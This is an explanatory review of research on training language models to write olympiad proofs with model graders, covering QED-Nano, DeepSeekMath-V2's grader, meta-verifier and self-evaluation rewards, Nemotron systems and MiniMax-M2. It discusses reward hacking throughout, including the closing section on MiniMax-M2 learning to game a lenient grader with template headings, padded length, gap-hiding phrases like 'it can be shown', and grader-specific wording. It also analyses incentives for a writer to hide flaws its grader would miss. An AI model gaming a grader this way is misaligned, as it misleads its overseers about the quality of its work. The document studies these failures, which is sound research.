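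Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a circle. QED-Nano, using the DeepSeek method, turned the geometry into a long coordinate calculation. Gemini gave the proof 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof used D first for a point and then for the quantity γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to that same quantity. It also contained another wrong formula and skipped major algebraic steps.

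The team did not consider this deliberate hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations on this problem. But a false acceptance in training encourages more such proofs, whatever the intent. The evaluator called QED-Nano's strong preference for heavy computation in geometry its main stylistic weakness.

The detailed comments cover 28 QED-Nano proofs, two for each of 14 problems, and show more lenient grading than the team's summary suggests. For 6 of the 14 proofs written in a single attempt, the evaluator thought that Gemini or its marking scheme had been too generous. One of the other proofs relied on the false claim that the function arctanh is convex between −1 and 1. It supported the claim by computing the first derivative and calling it the second, and the verifier missed the error. The evaluator gave 7 to another long coordinate proof after deciding to trust Gemini's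 judgement, so the human check was weakest on a kind of proof that the judge had already misgraded.

This sample could reveal crude hacking, such as proofs that imitate the headings of a marking scheme without any mathematics, but it can't measure how often the judge accepts subtly wrong proofs. One serious false acceptance in 28 proofs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%, even if the proofs are treated as independent. The evaluator gave full marks to only eight of them, so the sample contains few of the proofs that matter most for precision. The evaluator also belonged to the team and seems to have known Gemini's scores, since the comments refer to them.

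The larger limitation is that the check compared the evaluator's grades with Gemini's, not with those of GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the training reward. A direct test would compare GPT-OSS-20B's scores with human scores early and late in training to see whether the gap widens. The rise in Gemini's scores on ProofBench is indirect evidence that the model did more than learn to exploit the smaller grader's weaknesses, but only if Gemini does not share them.

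### Other open models

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also report gains on hard proofs from grader-based rewards in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They trained SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model, first with answer-based rewards and then with DeepSeekMath-V2 scoring each whole proof 0 or 1. The second stage raised the score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench from 25.2% to 38.1% but hardly changed scores on the easier half or on IMO-AnswerBench. It also included practice at repairing failed proofs, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

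Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is more vulnerable to flaws in the grader than an answer check is. Before grading, they replace any output that contains stray formatting markers or severe repetition with a harmless fallback answer, so the model can't earn a reward by confusing the grader. This filter can't catch a well-formatted wrong proof. When the grader accepts only one of eight attempts, they save that proof and train on it again later. This helps the model learn from rare successes, but if the grader was wrong to accept the proof, it also trains the model on the error again.

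Yang and colleagues used no proof grader in the reinforcement learning for Nemotron-Cascade 2, another 30-billion-parameter model. It learned to write proofs mainly by imitating 816,000 examples of writing and checking them, and with test-time search it scored 72.9% on IMO-ProofBench. Like QED-Nano's results on that benchmark, this suggests that imitation alone can teach a model much of what it needs to write good proofs. For evaluation, Yang and colleagues had a model grade each proof 64 times and gave the proof 0 if any grade was 0. On DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of the harder problems, this rule gave 57.7%, compared with 73.8% from a plain average and 61.9% from human markers.

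The model card for Nous Research's *Nomos 1* reports a score of 87 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, using its own search method. Nous Research has not published a detailed training recipe, so the result provides little evidence about grader-based rewards.

A newer system has had a stronger outside check, from the official markers of the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One version was trained with a reward much like DeepSeekMath-V2's, but without the part that rewards the model for judging its own proofs. The official markers gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its internal graders and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where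 the official markers gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the model graders share.

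## DeepSeekMath-V2: training the grader and checking its criticisms

QED-Nano's team used an existing model as the grader and gave it a marking scheme for every problem. For DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025, DeepSeek trained its own grader, which is given only the problem, the proof and one general rubric. Shao and colleagues wanted a method that could extend to open problems, which have no reference solution. They point out that people can find faults in a proof without having seen a correct one, and they expected that a model could learn to do the same. Training is needed because models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

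### The rubric and the expert scores

The rubric allows only the scores 1, 0.5 and 0, with 0.5 for a proof whose faults are minor. A proof that relies on a result from a paper can get a 1 only if it also proves that result. Before giving a score, the grader must write a critique covering the key steps and any steps it doubted. For each doubted step, it explains either why the step is right or how the error affects the proof.

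Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. Another DeepSeek reasoning model, not specially trained to write proofs, wrote them. Its proofs tended to be short and faulty, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs from different areas of mathematics. The paper doesn't give the sample size or the number of experts who read each proof.

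The grader learned from these scores by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each critique:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

R_format is 1 if the critique contains the required phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. If the experts scored a proof 0, the grader earns 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1.

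This reward treats false acceptances and false rejections alike, so the grader maximizes its expected reward by giving a proof a score of 1 whenever it estimates a better than even chance that the experts did. This threshold is lenient for a grader whose scores will train a proof writer.

### The right score for the wrong reason

R_score depends only on the score, so the grader can earn the full reward with a worthless critique. Suppose the experts gave a 0 to the flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, which writes n as 2k + 1 and then wrongly assumes in step 3 that k is even. In one critique, the grader objects that step 3 fails for n = 3, where k is 1. In another, it objects to the correct algebra in step 2. Both critiques end with a score of 0, so both earn a reward of 1.

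On hard problems most proofs are wrong, so a grader could score well by rejecting nearly everything and making up a plausible reason each time. It would also reject correct proofs, and its critiques would be useless for repairing a proof.

DeepSeek's remedy is meta-verification, or grading the critique itself. Experts gave critiques from the first version of the grader a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, using the same kind of reward as before. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and checks whether each reported flaw exists, whether the critique analyses it accurately, and whether the score fits the flaws. The rating is 0 if all the reported flaws are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are or if the flaws are real but the wording or the score is wrong.

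The grader's new reward is R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. For the flawed proof, with an expert score of 0, the rewards would be:

| Objection in the critique | Score given | Old reward | R_meta | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 is false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 is false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 2 and 3 are both false | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

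In the last row, a critique that misses the error gets a perfect rating because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept a critique that reports no errors "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Meta-verification therefore catches only invented flaws. Missed flaws are penalized through R_score, which depends on the expert's score.

### Did the critiques improve?

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's accuracy in predicting expert scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were part of the training reward, one would expect them to rise whether the critiques became more faithful or merely more convincing to the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings for this comparison.

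The averages are also harder to interpret because critiques that report no errors normally get a 1. If 40% of the critiques reported no errors, for example, the average rating of the others would have risen from 0.75 to about 0.93.

The new reward may also have made the grader more lenient towards errors that it suspects but can't locate. Suppose the experts gave each proof either 0 or 1. The grader now earns nothing for inventing an objection and 1 for accepting a correct proof. If it rejects a wrong proof without naming a flaw, it earns 0.5, because the printed instructions give a critique 0.5 when its score doesn't fit its findings. The grader therefore does best to accept a proof unless it thinks the chance of a fatal error is above two thirds. Under the old reward, the threshold was one half. Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out such a shift, because extra false acceptances can cancel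 out a fall in false rejections.

Kong and colleagues later trained their grader using a meta-verifier that compared each critique with an expert's analysis of the proof. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, and it could also penalise a critique for missing an error. That may be why the grader's verdicts improved as well as its explanations.

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to work without such an analysis. Shao and colleagues argue that this is feasible because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. They give no measurements for either claim.

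Independent evidence is mixed. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave school-level maths questions to 32 graduates. They were right 66% of the time when they answered directly, 82.5% when they reviewed two earlier answers, and 90.6% when they also had two such reviews to assess. Language models gained little from the same procedure. But the models were older and had no training in the task, and the questions were not proofs, so the result mainly shows that models don't automatically have the skill of assessing reviews.

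### Alternating between grader and proof writer

Each round of DeepSeek's training starts with the grader. A copy of the trained grader then learns to write proofs, with the grader's scores as the main part of its reward. From the second round on, the grader starts from a model that combines the previous round's grading and writing skills. Shao and colleagues produced this model by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates selected outputs.

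As the proof writer improves, its errors become subtler, and a grader trained on older proofs may miss them. Each round therefore needs newly labelled proofs, which take experts longer and longer to read. Shao and colleagues first sped up the labelling by giving experts several critiques of each proof to check, so that they didn't have to search for errors themselves. They then left the experts out, because the meta-verifier also checks critiques.

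DeepSeek kept using the approach. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method to improve its proofs. For general tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the model being trained as its own grader, and reinforcement learning trains it both to do the tasks and to grade them. The paper reports better performance with only a small number of human annotations.

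### How the automatic labels work

The labelling procedure has three settings, n, m and k:

1. The grader writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique with a score of 0 or 0.5, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique found a valid flaw, the label is 1. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

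Shao and colleagues don't publish the values of n, m and k. Suppose that n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and that the proof is again the flawed one about odd numbers:

| Critiques | Score | Objection | Checks that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five critiques | 1 | None | |
| One critique | 0.5 | The proof never states that n is positive | 1 of 5 |
| One critique | 0 | Step 3 fails when n = 3 | 5 of 5 |
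| One critique | 0 | Step 3 assumes that k is even without reason | 4 of 5 |

The lowest score is 0, and both critiques with that score are valid, so the label is 0. A majority vote would have accepted the proof, because five of the eight critiques listed no problems.

If only one critique had found the error in step 3, the proof would have had one valid critique with the lowest score, one fewer than the required k = 2. It couldn't have been labeled 1 either, because that critique had found a real flaw, so the proof would have been discarded or sent to an expert. If neither critique had found the error, the only objection left would have been the unfounded one about positive numbers, and the proof would have been labeled 1.

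This is a form of pessimistic aggregation in which an objection counts only after a check. Without the check, a large n would cause many correct proofs to be labelled incorrect. If each critique independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would get through 64 critiques without an objection. The error rate can be much higher than 5%. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts optimised for finding errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

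The rule for discarding proofs removes those whose critiques disagree most. Many of these contain a flaw that only one critique in n can find, and such proofs would probably be the most useful for training the next grader. Sending them to experts would keep them, but the paper doesn't report how many went to experts and how many were discarded.

### Agreement with experts

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues give only one sentence of evidence that the labels were good, reporting that they aligned well with expert judgement in quality checks. They give no agreement rate or sample size, and they don't report flawed proofs labelled 1 separately from correct proofs labelled 0.

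Human agreement with labels assigned by models can vary a lot between sources of proofs. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), human checkers reviewed labels that several models had agreed on. They confirmed 87% of the labels they checked in one group of olympiad proofs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 50% in a group written by DeepSeek-V3.1. The samples were small, with at most 30 proofs per group. A single overall agreement figure from DeepSeek would have been useful, but it could have hidden differences of this size.

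Expert markers make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues examined ten proofs that human markers had accepted but Gemini 3 Pro had rejected, and found that the model was right about a critical error in eight of them. Automatic labels based on many critiques per proof could therefore be better than one expert's reading when the grader can sometimes find the flaw. The contest results, which experts marked, suggest that the labels were good enough to train a strong proof writer.

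### Errors that no critique finds

A flawed proof gets a label of 1 if all n critiques miss the flaw. How much a larger n helps depends on the chance that a single critique finds it. If the critiques are independent, the chances of a miss are:

| Chance that one critique finds the flaw | All 8 miss it | All 64 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

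More critiques solve the problem in the top row but not the one in the bottom row. Flaws near the bottom can be common, since 15% of the wrong proofs in Kong and colleagues' test passed all eight judgements. Suppose DeepSeek's grader did no better, and the proof writer produced 1,000 new proofs, 200 of them correct. The grader would label 120 wrong proofs 1, and even if it also labelled every correct proof 1, 37.5% of the proofs with that label would be wrong. DeepSeek's grader may well be better than this and its n may be larger than eight, but the paper doesn't include the figures needed to tell.

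The meta-verifier can add to these errors by dismissing a correct objection. If each check confirms a real flaw 70% of the time, a majority of five confirms it about 84% of the time. If each check does so only 40% of the time, the majority's rate falls to 32%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when individual checks are usually wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found an extreme case in which majority voting lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on one test of step checking from 76.3% to 32.0%. It attributes such drops to models that apply the same wrong rule every time.

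A wrong label then harms the next round. Suppose a flawed proof has the label 1, and the new grader finds the flaw, describes it accurately and gives the proof 0. The meta-verifier rates the critique 1, but R_score is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so the total reward is 0. Accepting the proof instead earns the full reward. Training thus discourages the grader from reporting an error it had learned to detect, and the proof writer trained against this grader gets full marks for proofs containing that error. More proofs with the error then reach the next batch for labelling.

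Expert labels can cause the same damage, but an expert's oversights are less likely to match the model's. In DeepSeek's system, the proof writer starts as a copy of the grader, and one model learns both grading and meta-verification. These shared origins are a reason to expect shared blind spots, since three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were worst at judging their own proofs. Wen and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. When Qwen2.5-14B reviewed two wrong answers, it reached the right answer only about 1% of the time.

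The most direct test would be for experts to read a random sample of the proofs labelled 1 without seeing any critiques. Reviewing the grader's objections can't reveal these errors, because the grader raised none on most of these proofs. It is unclear from the sentence about quality checks which kind of review the experts did.

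## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding a model for judging its own proofs

A proof writer trained only on a grader's scores gets no reward for reporting that its own proof is wrong. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. It could repair a proof when given the grader's criticisms, so its difficulty was in finding the errors.

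DeepSeek therefore made self-verification part of training. The proof writer's instructions include the grader's whole rubric and ask for a solution followed by a self-evaluation in the same format as the grader's critique, with a discussion of doubtful steps and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The instructions tell the model to fix the flaws it finds and report any it can't fix. They also warn, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" In practice, the penalty depends on the grader noticing the error.

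### The reward, case by case

The reward for one attempt is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The symbols are:

- R_format is 1 if the solution and the self-evaluation follow the required format, and 0 otherwise.
- R_Y is the grader's score for the proof, also written s.
- s′ is the score that the proof writer gives its own proof.
- R_meta is the grader's rating of the self-evaluation, by the same meta-verification rules that DeepSeek used to train the grader.

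Shao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights 0.76 and 0.24. The formula gives these rewards:

| Proof and self-evaluation | s | s′ | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and recognised as correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but the writer reports a flaw that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, but called complete | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
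| Wrong, and the real flaw admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, but called correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, accepted by the grader and called correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, accepted by the grader, but the real flaw admitted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |

Meta-verification detects only invented flaws, so a self-evaluation that reports no flaws gets an R_meta of 1. The 0.50 for a proof with a minor gap is therefore a maximum, and poor wording in the self-evaluation would lower it.

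The reward is intended to make the writer check its proofs and fix the errors it finds. In the flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, the third step wrongly assumes that k is even. If the writer calls the proof correct and the grader finds the error, the reward is 0. If the writer points out in its self-evaluation that the step fails for n = 3, the reward is 0.24. If the writer finds the error before finishing and replaces the step with the fact that one of any two consecutive integers is even, the reward is 1.

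The last two rows show that the scheme rewards the writer for agreeing with the grader, even when the grader is wrong. If the grader accepts a wrong proof, the writer earns full marks by calling the proof correct and loses 0.24 by pointing out the real flaw. The formula compares the writer's score with the grader's score, not with the proof's actual correctness. It therefore doesn't penalize errors that both miss, and it discourages the writer from reporting errors that only the writer has noticed.

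The grader scores the proof without seeing the self-evaluation, so the self-evaluation affects only the part of the reward worth 0.24. Suppose the writer has found a real flaw, and the grader gives the proof 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Calling the proof correct earns 0.24q on average, and reporting the flaw with a score of 0 earns 0.24(1 − q), so reporting earns more if q is below one half. Most strong graders accept fewer than half of the wrong proofs they read, so the reward usually favours reporting the flaw. But Kong and colleagues note that only some of several independent judgements may find the critical flaw in a difficult proof. If most judgements would miss a flaw, q is above one half and the writer earns more by hiding it.

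### What the model learns from problems it can't solve

If the grader rejects every attempt in a group, a reward based only on the proof is 0 for all of them, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. The self-evaluation term can still give them different rewards. Suppose four attempts are all wrong and only one admits its flaw, so the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. The usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation, gives the honest attempt an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A lone correct proof among four would get the same advantages, so training reinforces the admitted failure as strongly as it would reinforce the correct proof.

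*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With that version, the honest attempt would get +0.18 and a lone correct proof about +0.75. It isn't clear which version DeepSeekMath-V2 used. With either version, the model learns to recognise failure on problems from which it would otherwise have learned nothing.

When a group also contains a correct proof, training treats the two kinds of failure differently. If a group has one correct proof, one wrong proof that admits its flaw and two wrong proofs that claim to be correct, the rewards are 1, 0.24, 0 and 0. The usual formula then gives advantages of +1.68, −0.17, −0.76 and −0.76, so training pushes against each confident failure more than four times as hard as against the honest one.

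The reward could also encourage a model to give up. On a very hard problem, a short attempt with an obvious gap reliably earns 0.24 if the model reports the gap honestly. A serious attempt might succeed 5% of the time, and when it fails, the model might spot its own error only half the time. If the grader catches every wrong proof, the serious attempt earns an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.24, or about 0.16. Shao and colleagues report no such behaviour, and an honest failure is better than a confident wrong proof. But they don't compare models trained with and without the self-evaluation term, so its effect is unmeasured.

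### Refinement by self-verification

DeepSeekMath-V2 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one attempt. On hard problems it often identifies its proof as invalid but reaches this limit before fixing it. In sequential refinement, the model receives its previous proof and self-evaluation and writes a new version of both. The process stops when the model gives itself a 1 or reaches a maximum number of attempts. A model that always called its proofs correct would stop after the first attempt, so this method depends on honest self-evaluation.

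Shao and colleagues tested it on the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the candidates from which the contest's problems are chosen. They ran 32 independent threads per problem, each with up to eight versions of the proof. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more versions. They also picked the proof that the model itself rated highest for each problem, and these proofs scored well above the average thread.

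DeepSeek's own final grader assigned these scores by a majority vote of 32 critiques. The curves therefore show that the writer's self-evaluation predicts the grader's verdict, which is what the reward trained it to do. They are weaker evidence that the proofs were correct, since a wrong proof counts as a success if both the writer and the grader rate it as correct.

### The high-compute search

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search in which one model writes all the proofs and all the critiques:

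1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 critiques of each proof.
2. The program ranks the proofs by average score, keeps the best 64 and pairs each with eight of its critiques. It chooses them at random but prefers critiques that report flaws.
3. For each of these 512 pairs, the model writes a revised proof that takes the critique into account. The revised proofs join the pool.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until all 64 critiques give some proof a 1.

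If every revised proof also gets 64 critiques, a full run produces about 8,300 proofs and 530,000 critiques for one problem. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of the search for Nemotron-Cascade 2, starting with 128 proofs, keeping the best 32 and running at most eight rounds.

The stopping rule is a strict form of pessimistic aggregation, and it works only if the grader rarely invents flaws. Even a 5% rate of false objections per critique would block almost every correct proof, so DeepSeek's training of the grader not to invent flaws matters even more for the stopping rule than for the training reward.

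The rule is less reliable against wrong proofs than it looks, because the search tries many proofs and stops at the first one that passes all 64 critiques. If each critique finds a subtle flaw only 5% of the time, about 38 of every 1,000 proofs with such a flaw would pass. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct after a long search than when only one proof is tried.

### The results and who graded them

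DeepSeek's own grader judged some of the results, and human experts judged others:

| Test | Method | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | One attempt, no refinement | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | DeepSeek's grader, majority of 8 critiques |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Sequential refinement | Scores rise with more rounds | DeepSeek's grader, majority of 32 critiques |
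| IMO 2025 | High-compute search | 5 of 6 problems (83.3%) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | High-compute search | 4 of 6 problems, partial credit on another (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | High-compute search | 118 out of 120 | Experts |

The first row is the weakest evidence. DeepSeek trained its proof writer to score well with this kind of grader and gave it the rubric, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. Some of the lead could come from a better fit to what the grader rewards.

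The expert-graded results are much stronger. The Putnam score beat the best human score that year by 28 points, and the IMO and CMO scores were at gold-medal level. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs, not the contests' official markers, and Shao and colleagues don't say how many experts read each one. The model was trained after the two 2024 contests, on problems from online contest collections. Unlike the QED-Nano team, Shao and colleagues don't describe removing test problems from the training set.

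The contests also provide a small test of self-verification. The experts judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and the proofs of all 20 had passed all 64 critiques. On the other four, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is the paper's best evidence that the model can tell whether its proofs are correct. But the model could have accepted a wrong final proof on only four problems, and the paper's word "typically" leaves open whether it did so on one of them.

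On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold level at the 2025 IMO scored 89.0% and 65.7% with different graders. By March 2026, Google's research agent Aletheia had reached 91.9% on the advanced half. Yang and colleagues regraded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the scores under their strict rule were close to the experts'. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was trained with the same data and reward method as DeepSeekMath-V2, and may miss the same errors as the original grader.

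### Self-checking without special training

Four months before DeepSeekMath-V2, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar result from prompts alone. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, then also Grok 4 and GPT-5, with no additional training. The same model does every job:

1. It writes a solution, under instructions that value rigour above a final answer and ask for partial results if it can't finish.
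2. It reviews and improves the solution. This gives it a fresh allowance of reasoning, because Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens on the first draft.
3. In a separate request, it acts only as a verifier and writes a bug report. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
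4. Optionally, it reviews the bug report and deletes objections that are wrong.
5. It revises the solution, and the cycle returns to the third step.

The program accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. The optional review is a form of meta-verification done by prompting, and DeepSeek later trained a model to do the same job.

With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. When MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions and pick their own best, they scored only 31.6% (Gemini), 21.4% (Grok) and 38.1% (GPT-5). Gemini's first successful runs on two of the problems had hints, one to use induction and the other to use coordinates. Later runs succeeded without the hints but cost more. All three models failed on Problem 6, where Gemini wrongly assumed that every tile must lie wholly to one side of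 the uncovered squares.

The comparison with MathArena's figures isn't quite even, because Huang and Yang ran the pipeline as many times as they needed, without reporting how many, and their evidence is the published proofs, not marks from outside experts. MathArena's independent test is more convincing. It ran their code with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, and the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place.

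Self-verification therefore doesn't need special training to be useful. DeepSeek's finding that an untrained proof writer overrates its work may not contradict this, because the set-ups differed. DeepSeek asked for the proof and the assessment in one output, while Huang and Yang made a separate request that told the model to look for errors and not to solve anything. A model may be better at criticising a proof when it can't see the reasoning that produced it. Huang and Yang also say that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but this is an impression from long use. GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the wrong proofs in the deliberately difficult set that Kong and colleagues collected.

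### Later systems

DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 102 out of 126 on the 2025 CMO, refining each solution until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of attempts. Yang and colleagues' much smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 also scored 35 on the IMO problems using DeepSeek's search procedure, although it had learned to write and check proofs by imitation, without a self-evaluation reward. A former IMO gold medallist graded all its solutions except the one to Problem 2. A language model graded that one with a marking scheme because it was a long coordinate calculation that was hard for a person to check.

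Other researchers have changed parts of the search. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tries to improve the first drafts with the method of the same name, which was already part of QED-Nano's training. MiniMax built a related search around its M3 model.

Moshkov and colleagues dropped the self-evaluation term when they adopted DeepSeek's reward. They don't explain why or compare training with and without it, but their model still improved quickly at writing proofs, so the term is evidently not essential.

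They also ran a DeepSeek-style search with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 hard problems. Each version wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, and accepted one only if up to 64 of its own checks, and at least 60, all gave it full marks. A jury of three models from other companies then graded the accepted proofs out of 7:

| Version of the model | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's score for those proofs |
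|---|---|---|
| Ordinary released model | 23 | 145 out of 161 |
| Trained with the proof reward | 23 | 152 out of 161 |
| Trained by imitation on proofs and critiques | 21 | 147 out of 147 |

The ordinary model lost 16 points on proofs that it had accepted unanimously, so at least three of those proofs were flawed. The version trained by imitation lost none. Its training data included about 236,000 examples of checking proofs and 52,000 of meta-verification. This suggests that practice at judging proofs makes a model a safer judge of its own work, though the jury may also have missed errors.

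A second test compared the versions as graders of the same 300 proofs, most of them difficult. Each judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgements were favourable:

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary released model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained with the proof reward | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained by imitation on proofs and critiques | 4.5% | 69.1% |
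| Both trained versions, 16 judgements | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Training with the proof reward made the model a much stricter judge, even though that reward didn't cover judging. It did less to help the model tell correct proofs from wrong ones. The ordinary model was 2.4 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one, and the model trained with the proof reward was 2.9 times as likely. The ratio was about 7 for the version trained by imitation and about 17 for the two trained versions together. Having a second model check the first helped more than repeating one model's checks, because the two versions missed different errors. A false rejection also does little harm in a search, since the rejected proof stays in the pool for revision.

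The strictest panel still accepted one proof that the jury scored 0. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions of the model gave it full marks all eight times, so no voting rule over those 24 judgements could have caught the error. The three versions come from the same model, as DeepSeek's proof writer and grader do.

At the 2026 IMO, the 16-judgement panel unanimously accepted a proof for each of the four problems that earned full marks, and never accepted one for Problems 3 or 6. The system overestimated its score because the average of the checks was too high for its best attempts at those two problems. After the contest, the system kept revising its solution to Problem 6 and found a better one, which the panel also rejected. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 out of 7.

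## MiniMax-M2: how training exploited a lenient grader

The QED-Nano team looked for reward hacking in their model and found no clear evidence of it. MiniMax found reward hacking in a training run for its M2 models, the predecessors of M3. The run, which Chen and colleagues described in June 2026, is the best-documented case of a proof writer learning to exploit a lenient grader.

In that run, one model graded every proof against one marking scheme. The training scores looked healthy for several hundred iterations, but when the researchers analysed the proofs, they found the writing had changed in four ways that raised the score without improving the mathematics.

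### Four changes in the writing

Chen and colleagues give these measurements from the run:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the visible proof, in characters | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |
| Proofs with features such as numbered step headings and a verification section | not given | 70–80% |
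| Proofs with a high training score but a low score from an independent scorer | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The visible proofs nearly tripled in length, and the hidden reasoning before them grew even faster. A longer proof is more likely to mention every intermediate result in the marking scheme. A grader is also less likely to notice one empty step among many sound ones.

The model settled on a single layout, with the opening "We are given", numbered steps, a verification section and a final answer block, and used it even where it made no mathematical sense. The layout imitates reference solutions and marking schemes, and the grader seems to have treated the resemblance as a sign of completeness. ProofGrader made the same mistake with proofs laid out like its marking scheme.

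Chen and colleagues report that, by the end, 70–80% of proofs had structural features such as the headings, and more than 80% followed the whole template, including the opening. A complete template can't be more common than its rarest feature, so the higher figure probably includes proofs that followed only most of it.

The model also learned to write phrases such as "it can be shown" or "after simplification" in place of the difficult argument. For example, a proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n might correctly reach 4k(k + 1) and then continue with "it can be shown that this is a multiple of 8", omitting the only step that needs an idea. Human readers easily catch such gaps, but the M2 grader seldom did, because the surrounding text was correct and contained the terms it was checking for.

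Finally, the model learned which phrasings its particular grader rewarded and which errors that grader tended to let pass. Chen and colleagues consider this the most harmful of the four changes, because the score can rise a lot while the proofs stay as bad or get worse. It is also the hardest to recognise in a single proof, since it shows only when another grader scores the same work differently.

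GRPO-style training probably speeds up changes of style. An opening phrase or a heading can be used on every problem, so if it raises the score even slightly, training reinforces it in group after group. Training reinforces a mathematical idea only occasionally, because an idea that solves one problem rarely solves the next.

### Checking the scores with a second grader

MiniMax compared the training scores, which ran from 0 to 1, with those of an independent scorer. Chen and colleagues counted a proof as a false positive if it got at least 0.7 in training and at most 0.3 from the independent scorer. The share of false positives rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

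The final figure looks small partly because it appears to be a share of all proofs, including those that scored badly in training. It also leaves out moderate overscoring, such as a proof that got 1.0 in training and 0.5 from the independent scorer.

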